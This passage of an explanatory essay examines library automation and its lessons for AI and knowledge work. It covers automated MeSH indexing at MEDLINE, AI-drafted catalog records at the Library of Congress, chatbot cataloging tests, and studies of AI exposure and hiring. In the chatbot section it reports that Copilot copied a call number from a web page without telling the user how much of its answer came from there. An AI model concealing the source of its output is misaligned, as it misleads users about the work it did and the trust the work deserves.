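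His earlier work shows how extending a trend can go wrong. In 2003 he calculated that if the growth rates of the 1990s continued, functional specialists would overtake reference librarians as the largest group in ARL libraries by 2017, though he found this difficult to imagine. By 2015 libraries had begun to describe many of the jobs as digital or subject specialist positions, so the two groups he had compared no longer covered the same work.

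In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They first judged 70 occupations by hand, with help from other machine learning researchers. They then trained a statistical model to relate those judgements to how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job required, and used it to score all 702. The model gave library technicians a probability of 0.99, library assistants 0.95 and librarians 0.65.

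Frey and Osborne's scores resemble what economists now call exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. Many readers took the scores as forecasts of job losses, but Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would go. They suggested that the high-risk occupations might be automated over "a decade or two", which would end in 2033 at the latest. The Bureau expects there to be 68,100 library technicians in 2035, so a score of 0.99 would be badly wrong if it had meant that the occupation was almost certain to disappear by 2033.

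The scores did better at ranking the occupations. Between 2012 and 2021, academic libraries lost 36 per cent of their support staff but only 10 per cent of their librarians, and doctoral universities gained librarians. The Bureau likewise expects technicians and assistants to decline while librarians increase slightly. However, the losses also reflect closed colleges, digital collections and budgets, none of which Frey and Osborne's model measured. Support staff in research libraries had been declining relative to professionals since 1990, so anyone who extended that trend in 2013 would also have expected them to fare worse.

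## Machine indexing and AI-drafted catalog records, 2010 to 2026

One of the largest transfers of judgement to software has been in subject indexing, although in 1969 Kilgour, OCLC's founder, was much more hopeful about computers describing books than about them choosing subject headings. Since April 2022, software has assigned the subject terms for new articles in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical research, and people have checked only part of the output. The Library of Congress has tested a more cautious arrangement for ebooks, in which AI drafts the catalog record and a cataloger corrects and approves it.

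### From suggestions to automatic indexing

MEDLINE makes up most of PubMed, a free search site. Each MEDLINE article carries terms from a controlled list called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which serve the same purpose as the subject headings in a library catalog. These terms matter most to people who review all the evidence on a treatment, because a study they fail to find cannot affect their conclusions.

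MEDLINE's indexers could not keep up with the number of new articles. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that indexing took two to three months and cost about $10 an article. MEDLINE added 734,052 indexed articles in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023. At that price, indexing the 2023 articles by hand would have cost nearly $13 million. The backlog peaked at more than 850,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Office Hours* (2024), a recorded talk for PubMed users.

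The library had been moving towards automation for twenty years. In 2002 it gave its indexers a program that suggested terms for each article. The program offered long lists to avoid missing relevant terms, and between 2007 and 2010 only about 30 per cent of its suggestions were correct. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* explains that the lists slowed indexers down. An indexer who saw an unexpected term could not tell whether the program was wrong or she had overlooked something, so she had to go back to the article.

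*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) traces how the National Library of Medicine expanded automated indexing. In 2011 a more selective version of MTI became the first-line indexer for 14 journals, and by 2015 it covered 51. The library began a trial of automatic indexing in 2019 and had extended it to 40 per cent of MEDLINE journals by 2021. In December 2021 it announced that it would move to automated indexing for MEDLINE, in a notice reprinted in *National Library of Medicine (NLM) is Transitioning to Automated MeSH Indexing* (Price, 2021). The usual wait for indexing had been one to three months, and it fell to one day once the change was complete.

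### How the software learns

MTIA, the program that took over in 2022, worked mainly from a dictionary of MeSH terms, synonyms and other trigger phrases. People had added hundreds of rules to it over the years. For example, the word "patients" normally produced the term "Humans", but a rule blocked this in veterinary journals, where the patients are usually animals.

In spring 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network. Its output depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on indexing rules written by people. The library trained MTIX on millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022, together with the MeSH terms already assigned to them. For each article, the program received the title, abstract, journal name, and years of publication and indexing, and estimated how likely each term was to apply. Training then adjusted the numbers to bring these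 estimates closer to the terms in the record. After enough examples, the program could estimate which terms suited an article that nobody had indexed.

MTIX can recognise "Hip Fractures" in the phrase "hip and knee fractures", even though the two words are apart. It does not assign "Elephants" to an article that uses the phrase "the elephant in the room". It can also assign a term for something the abstract never mentions, if articles with similar abstracts usually had that term.

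MTIX uses only the title and abstract, while human indexers could read the whole article. Publishers' licences do not allow the library to process the full text by computer, and many articles would be too long for the program. MTIX also has trouble with new MeSH terms, because it needs many examples of a term before it can assign it well. Indexers used to produce those examples in their ordinary work, but they no longer index large numbers of articles by hand, so the library has to use word matching for new terms. In 2024 it was looking for other ways to produce examples, possibly with help from other AI.

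### The library's own measurements

The library compares the software's terms with those a human indexer chose for the same article. Precision is the share of the software's terms that the indexer also chose, and recall is the share of the indexer's terms that the software found. F1 combines the two into one score, which is low if either is low. The precision and recall figures below come from the talk, which used about 32,000 articles. The F1 scores come from the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), which used about 40,000.

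| | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 74% | 76% |
| Recall | 49% | 72% |
| F1, all terms | 58% | 74% |
| F1, groups studied, such as "Humans" or "Female" | 62% | 87% |
| F1, types of publication, such as clinical trials | 67% | 88% |

MTIX found many more of the right terms than MTIA did, without adding a larger share of wrong ones. Two indexers given the same article often choose different terms, so MTIX's F1 of 74 per cent does not mean that a quarter of its work was wrong.

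To find out how many of the differences were real errors, the library ran MTIX on 185 recent articles and asked indexers to judge each disagreement with the original indexing. They rated almost two-thirds of MTIX's extra terms as equal to or better than the original terms, and only 12 per cent as plainly wrong. When the library counted the good extra terms as correct, precision rose from 72 to 88 per cent. Recall rose only from 67 to 69 per cent, because most of the missing terms were real omissions. The indexers looked only at disagreements, so they would not have found concepts that both MTIX and the original indexer had missed.

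People review roughly a third of the articles, generally within two weeks. They focus on subjects that readers often search for, such as genes and proteins, and on types of publication such as clinical trials. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) report in *Still a filtering failure* that reviewers are instructed to leave a term in place unless they are sure it is wrong, and generally not to add missing terms outside a narrow set. These instructions are better suited to removing wrong terms than to finding missing ones, which are MTIX's more common fault.

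### What other librarians found

Amar-Zifkin and colleagues tested MTIA on articles it had indexed in February and March 2023, excluding any whose indexing people had revised. Two librarians independently read each article's title and abstract and noted its main concepts before they saw the software's terms. Of the 711 articles they assessed, 334 (47 per cent) had faulty indexing, and 307 of those lacked a term for an important concept. One Canadian study of flu vaccination after heart attacks and similar events had no term for cardiovascular disease. The software also assigned some wrong terms. A paper on chronic urticaria, an itchy skin condition, got the term "Copper", probably because its authors had shortened the condition's name to CU.

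The librarians' results show that someone who searched by MeSH terms alone could miss a large share of the relevant articles. Because the librarians did not test human indexing in the same way, they could not determine whether MTIA did worse than people.

Askin and colleagues compared indexing by people, MTIA and MTIX, using a search filter that reviewers apply to remove animal studies. The filter drops any article that has an animal term but lacks the term "Humans", so it also drops studies of people that were indexed that way. Human studies made up 2.2 per cent of the dropped articles indexed by people, 4.2 per cent of those indexed by MTIA, and 1.1 per cent (25 of 2,285) of those indexed by MTIX.

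MTIX did better than human indexers on this test, but telling people from animals is one of the things it does best, with an F1 of 96 per cent for "Humans". It is weaker at identifying newborns, adolescents, young adults and people over 80, whom abstracts often don't mention separately. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* examined articles that use the word "apple" figuratively or in a name. Giustini and colleagues report that 135 of 1,705 records wrongly had the term for apple trees. They blame MTIX, while Askin and colleagues blame MTIA, so it would be unwise to count the finding against either.

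Most of the evidence on MTIX's overall quality comes from the National Library of Medicine, which developed it. The library's researchers were also first authors on 42 of the 64 publications that Giustini and colleagues reviewed. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) announced in June, in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer*, that they would repeat the broad MTIA study on MTIX, but they had no results yet.

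Some of the human studies that MTIA mislabelled remain uncorrected years later, even though the software has improved. Hundreds of research reviews published while MTIA was in use relied on the animal filter, and nobody knows how many of their conclusions would have changed with correct labels. The library has considered using MTIX to update old records, but only on a limited scale. Updating them would make it harder for researchers to repeat earlier searches and get the same results.

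Librarians now advise searchers to use ordinary words alongside MeSH terms, and authors to include likely MeSH terms in their abstracts. Some of the indexers' work has therefore moved to searchers and authors, as scanning moved to borrowers with self-checkout. But searchers, unlike borrowers, cannot easily check the result, because they do not see the articles their search missed.

### Drafting records at the Library of Congress

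The Library of Congress became interested in AI cataloging because it had a large backlog of ebooks. In 2022, a cataloging division and LC Labs, the Library's innovation group, began an experiment called Exploring Computational Description. The initial budget was $250,000 for experimental work by an outside contractor, according to *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026).

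The Library supplied about 23,000 ebooks, mostly in English, and the MARC records its catalogers had already made for them. The contractor tested five open-source models by comparing their output with these records. To find a title, a model had to mark its words on the page. Subject headings were harder because a heading such as "New York (N.Y.)—Social life and customs" can apply to a book that doesn't contain those words. There were about 450,000 possible subjects, and about half of the subject terms in the test records appeared only once, which gave a model very little to learn from.

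Caroline Saccucci, who led the experiment with Abigail Potter, reports in the Library of Congress' *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books* that only the Library's own control numbers reached its target of 95 per cent on F1. Annif, an indexing program from the National Library of Finland, scored 35 per cent on subjects. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, scored 26 per cent at predicting the headings catalogers had chosen. Saccucci does not name the versions. The Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description*, a summary of the first phase, reports an accuracy of over 95 per cent for authors and titles too. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

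In the second phase, from 2023 to 2024, the contractor tried to produce complete MARC records from whole ebooks. Most of the published results come from models made by the French company Mistral, because Meta's Llama-2-13b and Llama-3-8b often failed to return data in a usable form. The best results came from a Mistral model, which the Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* calls Mixtral 7b, after further training on 1,570 of the Library's records. When the contractor tested it on another 400 records, the model was roughly 80 per cent accurate or better on most fields, but Schumann and colleagues put its accuracy on subjects at about 50 per cent.

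Saccucci thought the first phase had used too few books, and the Library added about 100,000 more. But the second phase used only 1,570 records for the extra training, so it was a poor test of whether more data would help. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

The scores could be too high or too low. Many of the ebooks had gone through the Library's programme for cataloging books before publication, and publishers often print the resulting record inside the book, so a model could have copied part of the answer. This would not be possible with a book nobody had cataloged. The original training data for some models may also have included the Library's records. On the other hand, the Library notes that catalogers often agree with one another on subjects less than half the time, so a heading that differed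 from the one in the record could still be good.

Even high accuracy in each field leaves catalogers with a lot of checking. If a record has ten fields and each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 60 per cent of records will be free of errors. At 80 per cent accuracy, the share falls to about 11 per cent. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult books, so more records would be error-free, but a cataloger would still have to check the records to know which ones.

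### What the cataloger sees

The second phase also produced trial screens for catalogers, which showed the ebook beside the draft record. A model could easily copy an author's name from the title page, but the title page might not give the agreed form of the name, so the system searched the Library's authority files for likely matches and ranked them for the cataloger to choose from. It did the same for subject headings.

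To make these matches, the system turned each name or heading into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for terms with similar meanings. It could then find an official heading close in meaning to the model's suggestion even if the wording was different. The screen could also show how catalogers had treated similar books, information they normally look up themselves. In interviews, catalogers had asked for this feature and for a confidence level with each suggestion.

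Reviewers marked suggested subjects as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong. They left about 250 comments on the wrong ones. Some headings had their parts in the wrong order or were in the wrong MARC field, which a program could often detect. Others named a smaller geographic area than the book covered, which a reviewer had to know the book's contents to notice.

About a dozen catalogers helped with the tests. Saccucci had expected them to be uneasy, but found them curious and open-minded. They had volunteered, though, so their colleagues may have been less enthusiastic. Staff whom Schumann and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 had not decided how accurate a draft must be or whether to tell other libraries that AI had helped write a record. The second decision affects those libraries because they copy the Library's records through OCLC.

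A third phase of the experiment began in August 2024. It moved the work to before publication and switched from MARC to BIBFRAME, a newer format for catalog data. Saccucci and Potter (2025), in *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, reported accuracy of up to 99 per cent for fields such as title and author, but below 50 per cent for subject and genre. The models included GPTs and open-source models such as Mistral's. The Library concluded that catalogers still had to review the output.

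### Chatbots as catalogers

A library that can't spend $250,000 can try an ordinary chatbot. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, Holstrom tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot but did not give model numbers. He used forty items: ten well-known books, ten obscure books, ten books he had made up, and ten articles supplied in full. He checked whether each heading the chatbots suggested was on the Library of Congress's official list. The table shows the share of headings that were not on it.

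| | Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Well-known books | 29% | 25% |
| Obscure books | 35% | 25% |
| Invented books | 49% | 26% |
| Full-text articles | 51% | 27% |

Holstrom believes that both chatbots, especially Copilot, relied on copying existing records. His figures support this for Copilot, which did much worse on items that had probably never been cataloged, but ChatGPT's results hardly changed. Once, when asked for a call number, Copilot cited a web page with the book's front matter, which included the Library of Congress's class number. Like a copy cataloger, Copilot had found somebody else's work, but it didn't tell the user how much of its answer came from there.

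Most of the unofficial headings were still about the right subject. Excluding the invented books, Holstrom judged only 6 per cent of Copilot's headings and 4 per cent of ChatGPT's to be inaccurate. A program can compare a heading with the official list, so unofficial headings should be among the easier errors to catch. A valid heading that is too broad is harder to detect. The chatbots also suggested some useful topics that catalogers had left out. For a book on cycling in Seattle, they proposed public health and climate change, while the Library of Congress had assigned only cycling and urban transport.

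*Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice* (Heng, Lampron and Han, 2026) compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Copilot. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did better than the other two, and all four gave better results when the prompt included cataloging rules and an example. None met cataloging standards without human review.

The same three researchers and a colleague also tested these four chatbots twice, eight months apart, using four prompts on each of the same seven items, which included novels, a book in Punjabi and a serial. The first round used ChatGPT 4o and unspecified versions of the others. All four had been updated by the second round, but the new versions were also unspecified. *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging* (Han, Heng and colleagues, 2026) reports clear improvement. The chatbots copied titles and other details more accurately, and generally indicated when information was missing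 instead of making it up. Detailed prompts no longer had a consistent advantage over simple ones.

Subject headings and links to authority records remained weak, and the links were often wrong. The researchers gave no overall scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear, and seven items are too few to represent a library's collection. They published the retest in August 2026, before that autumn's models were released. If chatbots improved visibly in eight months, even year-old results may understate what a library could now get from one.

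### Time, jobs and objections

Libraries have begun to use AI on material that might otherwise have received little attention. *AI in Action* (Vila and Yost, 2026) reports that the University of Miami generated summaries for more than 1,000 marine science theses. In 2024, Texas State University learned that nearly a hundred of its ebooks had no catalog records and that the vendor could not supply any. Aycock uses this case in *Prompting Generative AI to Catalog* to examine what AI can do. When the alternative may be no record at all, errors are easier to accept than in work that a cataloger would have done well.

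Two surveys by library suppliers show wide differences in AI use. OCLC's *What 698 Library Leaders Are Telling Us About AI* (2026) covers directors of American academic and public libraries. Twenty-four per cent used AI every day, but the share was 67 per cent at large research libraries and 14 per cent at small public ones. Thirty-three per cent of all directors were more concerned than excited about AI in their library, and only 13 per cent were more excited than concerned. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 1,095 academic librarians in 88 countries for *Librarian of the Future*. Of these, 67 per cent used AI at work at least weekly, but only 30 per cent said their institution had an AI policy in effect. These figures cover all uses of AI, including writing emails, so they do not show that AI is drafting many catalog records.

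It is still unclear whether AI drafts save catalogers time. The Library of Congress's scores measure how closely a draft matches an existing record, not how many minutes a cataloger needs to correct it. Suppose an original record takes two hours, with 40 minutes for description, 20 for names, and 60 for subjects and class number. A good draft might cut the description to 5 minutes and the names to 10. If the cataloger still needs 50 minutes to examine the book and judge the subject headings, the total falls to 65 minutes. She could finish in 15 by accepting the headings without checking them, but they are the part most likely to be wrong. Machine suggestions can even slow the work, as poor ones did for some MEDLINE indexers.

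One person at the Library of Congress told Schumann and colleagues that AI might create more work for a while, because setting up and supervising AI projects can take longer than cataloging the books. The interviewee did not expect AI to ever replace catalogers. Even so, many staff were worried about their jobs.

There is even less evidence about the jobs themselves. Automatic indexing clearly replaced most of the routine work of MEDLINE's indexers, but Giustini and colleagues found no publication that had assessed the effect of such systems on labour, so the number of indexers who left, retrained or became reviewers is unknown. The growth in articles makes the effect harder to judge, because the library might have needed many more indexers if it had continued indexing by hand.

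Some catalogers object to the arrangement even if it works. Frenzel (2024), of the London School of Economics, argues that fully automated cataloging with generative AI is neither technically workable nor ethically responsible, and calls for cautious use under human oversight. The essay *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop* rejects the role of overseer too. Its author, a cataloger, says no colleague wants to become "a proofreader for a bot", and warns that a library would need only a few people to do it. The essay also objects to the energy AI uses.

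The complaint about proofreading is stronger than it would have been in the 1970s. Support staff who moved from filing cards to checking shared records usually gained more interesting work, but a cataloger who moves from choosing subject headings to approving them loses some of the most interesting part of the job. Whether the prediction about jobs comes true depends on how much work is waiting. The Library of Congress could use any time it saved to reduce its backlog of ebooks. A library with no backlog and a shrinking budget could leave its next cataloging vacancy unfilled, as many of OCLC's first members did.

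## Forecasts for AI and knowledge work compared with the library record

A library that saves cataloging time can work through its backlog or leave its next vacancy unfilled. Economists want to know which choice employers in other fields will make as they adopt generative AI. Some researchers estimate how much of each job AI could do, others study what people use it for, and others follow payrolls to see who gets hired. Libraries offer a useful check on all of this work because they already have several decades of results from automation.

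### What AI could do

The most widely used exposure scores for generative AI come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). People and the AI model GPT-4 rated the tasks that the US government lists for each occupation, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half. The scores do not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

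Someone applying this rule to libraries in 1971 could have identified cataloging as exposed. The score would not have shown that support staff would do the copying, or that libraries would hire more reference librarians. The result also depends on the cut-off. In Berkowitz's stopwatch test, copying a record took 58 per cent as long as writing one, which would narrowly have missed it.

The scores also depend on the AI that does the rating. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues that reapplied the 2023 rules with three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that combine mental and physical work, both of which are common in libraries. Lund and colleagues also cite a study by Frank and colleagues, which compared a decade of exposure scores and found them only weakly related. No single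 score predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a combination of five predicted it much better.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published an index of how far AI could automate different occupations, with separate scores for library occupations. For this index, presented in *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) asked 1,640 people working in Poland how far AI could automate tasks in their own field. Experts reviewed a large sample of the answers, and an AI model then used the results to score the tasks in the international classification of occupations from 0 (no potential for automation) to 1 (full potential). The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which shows how much the scores of tasks within an occupation differ.

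| Occupation | Average score | Spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data entry clerks (the highest score) | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| General office clerks | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Librarians and related professionals | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Library clerks | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Gallery, museum and library technicians | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The ILO's index rates librarians as more exposed than their support staff, the reverse of Frey and Osborne's order in 2013. Much of the difference comes from the technology each team considered. The ILO's index covers only generative AI, which works mainly with language, images and code, while Frey and Osborne considered computers and machines in general. A sorting machine like Toronto's would not affect the ILO's scores, so a technician with a low score could still lose work to other kinds of automation.

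The index also gives every task in an occupation equal weight. Suppose a library clerk has two tasks: updating records, which scores 0.8, and shelving, which scores 0.1. The average is 0.45. If she spends four days a week shelving and one updating records, the average weighted by time is 0.24.

Gmyrek and colleagues warn that their figures are an upper limit on the jobs AI could affect, as of early 2025. In 2023 they had rated tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments as high as 0.9. They later lowered some of these scores because two years of experience showed that many of the tasks still needed a good deal of human effort. Scores for software and financial occupations rose over the same period because AI had improved.

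### What people use AI for

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an Economic Index based on how people use Claude. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) uses these records to develop a measure called observed exposure, which combines what language models could do in theory with what people already use them for. The June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that observed exposure is generally lower than the share of work that users say AI could do, which is in turn lower than theoretical exposure.

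The June edition also rates how many decisions users leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code, a tool that can carry out long tasks by itself, scored 0.37 points higher on average than the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of that gap came from users leaving more decisions to Claude on the same kind of work. A typical blog post took thirteen exchanges in the chat product or Cowork but one instruction in Claude Code. The effect of the technology depends partly on how people organise the work, as Iacono and Kling had argued about office computers.

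In conversations about tasks from higher-paid occupations, Claude produced more text in each reply, but users also replied more often. Anthropic considers this more consistent with AI helping people than with AI replacing them. But usage data, though good evidence of which tasks people hand over, are poor evidence of what happens to jobs. A busy user might be doing the work of a colleague whose post is now vacant. Similarly, OCLC's computers recorded which libraries had used which catalog records, but Hewitt still had to interview library directors to find out how many posts had gone.

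Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users. Ten per cent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Respondents worried more about beginners, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60 per cent. People with at least fifteen years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects, although this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The survey is weak evidence about librarians, since about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics and only 12 per cent were women.

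### Who gets hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) measures changes in employment directly, using records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using the 2023 scores, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

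Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers who started in the two most exposed groups, there would have been 110 if employment had kept pace with the other groups, but there were 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

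The gap came from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave more often than before, but employers took on fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Among firms they could follow from 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When they allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to about 9 points and was only weakly significant. Employers may have been hiring fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or partly because of it. The exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the recent gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

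Higher interest rates look like a weaker explanation. In February 2026 the same economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment as a whole but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August revision, the 18-point difference was almost unchanged after they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

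Evidence from Denmark points the other way. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official employment records. The revised abstract reports no effect larger than 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours after two years, even in early-career jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, their March 2026 update, found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers reported benefits, but again found no effect on earnings or hours.

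The Danish and American results are hard to reconcile, because a workplace that hired fewer beginners should normally have recorded fewer hours. Differences between the two labour markets may explain some of the gap, as may the periods covered, since the American data run to June 2026, well past the two years in the Danish estimate. Another possible reason is that Humlum and Vestergaard compared how outcomes changed in groups that differed in their use of AI. If employers without chatbots also cut back on hiring because they expected to use AI later, that comparison would miss part of the effect. Neither study follows libraries separately, and ADP's full-time sample would leave out part-time student assistants.

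### Why it matters which tasks go

Exposure scores count how many tasks AI could affect. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the difficulty of those tasks also matters. Their model has three main assumptions. People with more expertise can do everything that people with less can, but not the reverse. Each job combines easy and hard tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that machines don't. Once a machine takes over a task, workers no longer need the expertise for it.

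Suppose a job has four tasks that require expertise of 1, 2, 4 and 5, an average of 3. If a machine takes over the two easiest, the average for the remaining tasks rises to 4.5, and Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise and fewer people to qualify. If the machine takes over the two hardest instead, the average falls to 1.5. Anyone with expertise of 2 can now do the job, so more people enter it and pay falls.

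Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who then had more time to solve problems. They also took over the harder parts of an inventory clerk's job, such as working out prices, and left the clerk with counting and stocking. The table gives Autor and Thompson's estimates, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

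| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson also tested the model on 303 occupations, because two examples could easily have been chosen to fit it. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and used how rare and specialised the vocabulary was to estimate how much expertise each task required. In occupations that lost easy tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to show the opposite pattern. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them.

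In libraries, the model best fits the entry requirements for support staff. Computers removed much of their typing and filing, and libraries gave them copy cataloging, which was harder. Formal requirements then rose at Johnson's college and at the University of New Mexico. The model fits pay less well, because universities often tied it to the pay of other campus staff.

Shared records removed the expert part of cataloging an ordinary book, and less expert people entered the work, as the model predicts. Copying records also took much less time, so cataloging departments needed fewer people in all. The number of cataloging librarians in large research libraries fell by 28 per cent between 1985 and 2000. Those who remained were left with more of the difficult books, much as the accounting clerks were left with the problems. The model would predict higher pay for them, but the staffing figures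 for those years do not show whether they got it.

The number of catalogers may also have fallen because libraries need only a limited amount of cataloging, which Autor and Thompson's model leaves out. They assume that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep up demand for its workers, though they acknowledge that demand might run out. A library needs only one catalog record per book, and cheaper cataloging does not give it a reason to buy many more books, so once the backlog is gone, higher productivity means fewer hours of work.

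In the model, the tasks that remain after automation stay with the same occupation, but library managers moved copy cataloging from librarians to support staff. Whether AI makes a job more or less expert will likewise depend on who gets the remaining tasks. At the Library of Congress, AI was good at copying titles and poor at choosing subjects, so a cataloger using it would keep the harder work. In MEDLINE, by contrast, software took over choosing the subject terms.

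### Vacancies and new hires

Libraries cut cataloging staff mainly by leaving posts empty when people left. American employers also seem to have avoided large-scale dismissals in jobs exposed to AI so far, since fewer workers were leaving those jobs than before. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. Unlike the number of catalogers, which fell, total employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing in June 2026.

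The fall in hiring is the closest parallel between AI and library automation. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of new professionals at large research libraries who went into cataloging or other technical services fell by two-thirds. In both cases, people already in the occupation mostly stayed and beginners found fewer openings. The staff of cataloging departments then grew older. If employers keep hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, the workers in those jobs should grow older too, and the change will be visible in payroll data within a few years.

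Libraries hired more reference librarians and subject specialists while they hired fewer catalogers, so beginners could more easily find another job in the same profession. In the ADP data, the exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, and their decline alone would have cut the age group's employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in other occupations made up most of the loss, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. But a young programmer who takes one of those other jobs may have to give up the career she trained for.

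### Cheaper staff and new specialists

Academic libraries moved much of their cataloging from librarians to lower-paid support staff. The AI studies show no clear sign of a similar shift. If anything, the American figures suggest the opposite, because employment fell among young workers, who usually earn less, but not among experienced workers. However, payroll records list people's occupations, not their tasks, so they would not show a legal assistant taking over work from a lawyer in the same firm. Researchers learned who cataloged books by asking libraries which staff did which tasks, and economists would need similar surveys to detect such changes elsewhere.

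Some work may be passing from paid workers to people who do it unpaid, as checking out books passed from library staff to borrowers. In Anthropic's survey, 27 per cent of users said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Someone who drafts a contract or translates a letter with AI is like a borrower at a self-checkout machine, but may be much less able to tell whether the result is right.

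In Denmark, employers gave workers new duties in producing content, overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems, according to the University of Chicago's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Workers who used chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more relevant, but too few moved to raise average earnings. So far, the Danish changes look more like the experience of catalogers in the 1990s, who added database work to their existing duties, than like the near-tripling of functional specialists in research libraries between 1985 and 2000.

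MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and colleagues, who found that people doing new work earned a premium because their expertise was scarce. American factories built during the Second World War, for example, seem to have helped local workers into better-paid jobs. But the people who lost the old work do not necessarily earn this premium. Research libraries filled many of their new specialist posts with people who had no library degree, and companies adopting AI may also hire from outside the occupations it changes.

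Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an occupation's growth was related to how people used AI in it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where users mostly worked with Claude, employment was flat or rising, with a small gain for workers over 40. This fits the library record, in which cataloging shrank while posts for computing and subject specialists increased. The finding could also mean that growing occupations had more of the varied work that suits collaboration.

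### The pace of change

Libraries changed slowly. OCLC's online system started in 1971, but support staff were still taking over parts of original cataloging in the 1990s. Workers have adopted AI far faster. Anthropic (2025) reports that the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 per cent in two years, whereas electricity took more than thirty years to reach farm households after it reached cities. Anyone with a web browser can try a chatbot, while a library joining OCLC needed special terminals, a telephone line and an agreement on fees.

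Employment has changed less dramatically. The number of young workers in exposed American jobs fell by about 3 per cent a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with about 2 per cent a year for catalogers between 1985 and 2000. The 3 per cent figure probably exaggerates how fast AI is changing employment, because everyone leaves the 22-to-25 age group within four years, so its numbers drop quickly when hiring slows, whereas a cataloger might stay in her post for thirty years. The Danish evidence suggests an even slower effect. Employment data through mid-2026 are closer to the library record than the speed of AI adoption would suggest, but they mostly reflect what earlier AI models could do.

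### Where the comparison may fail

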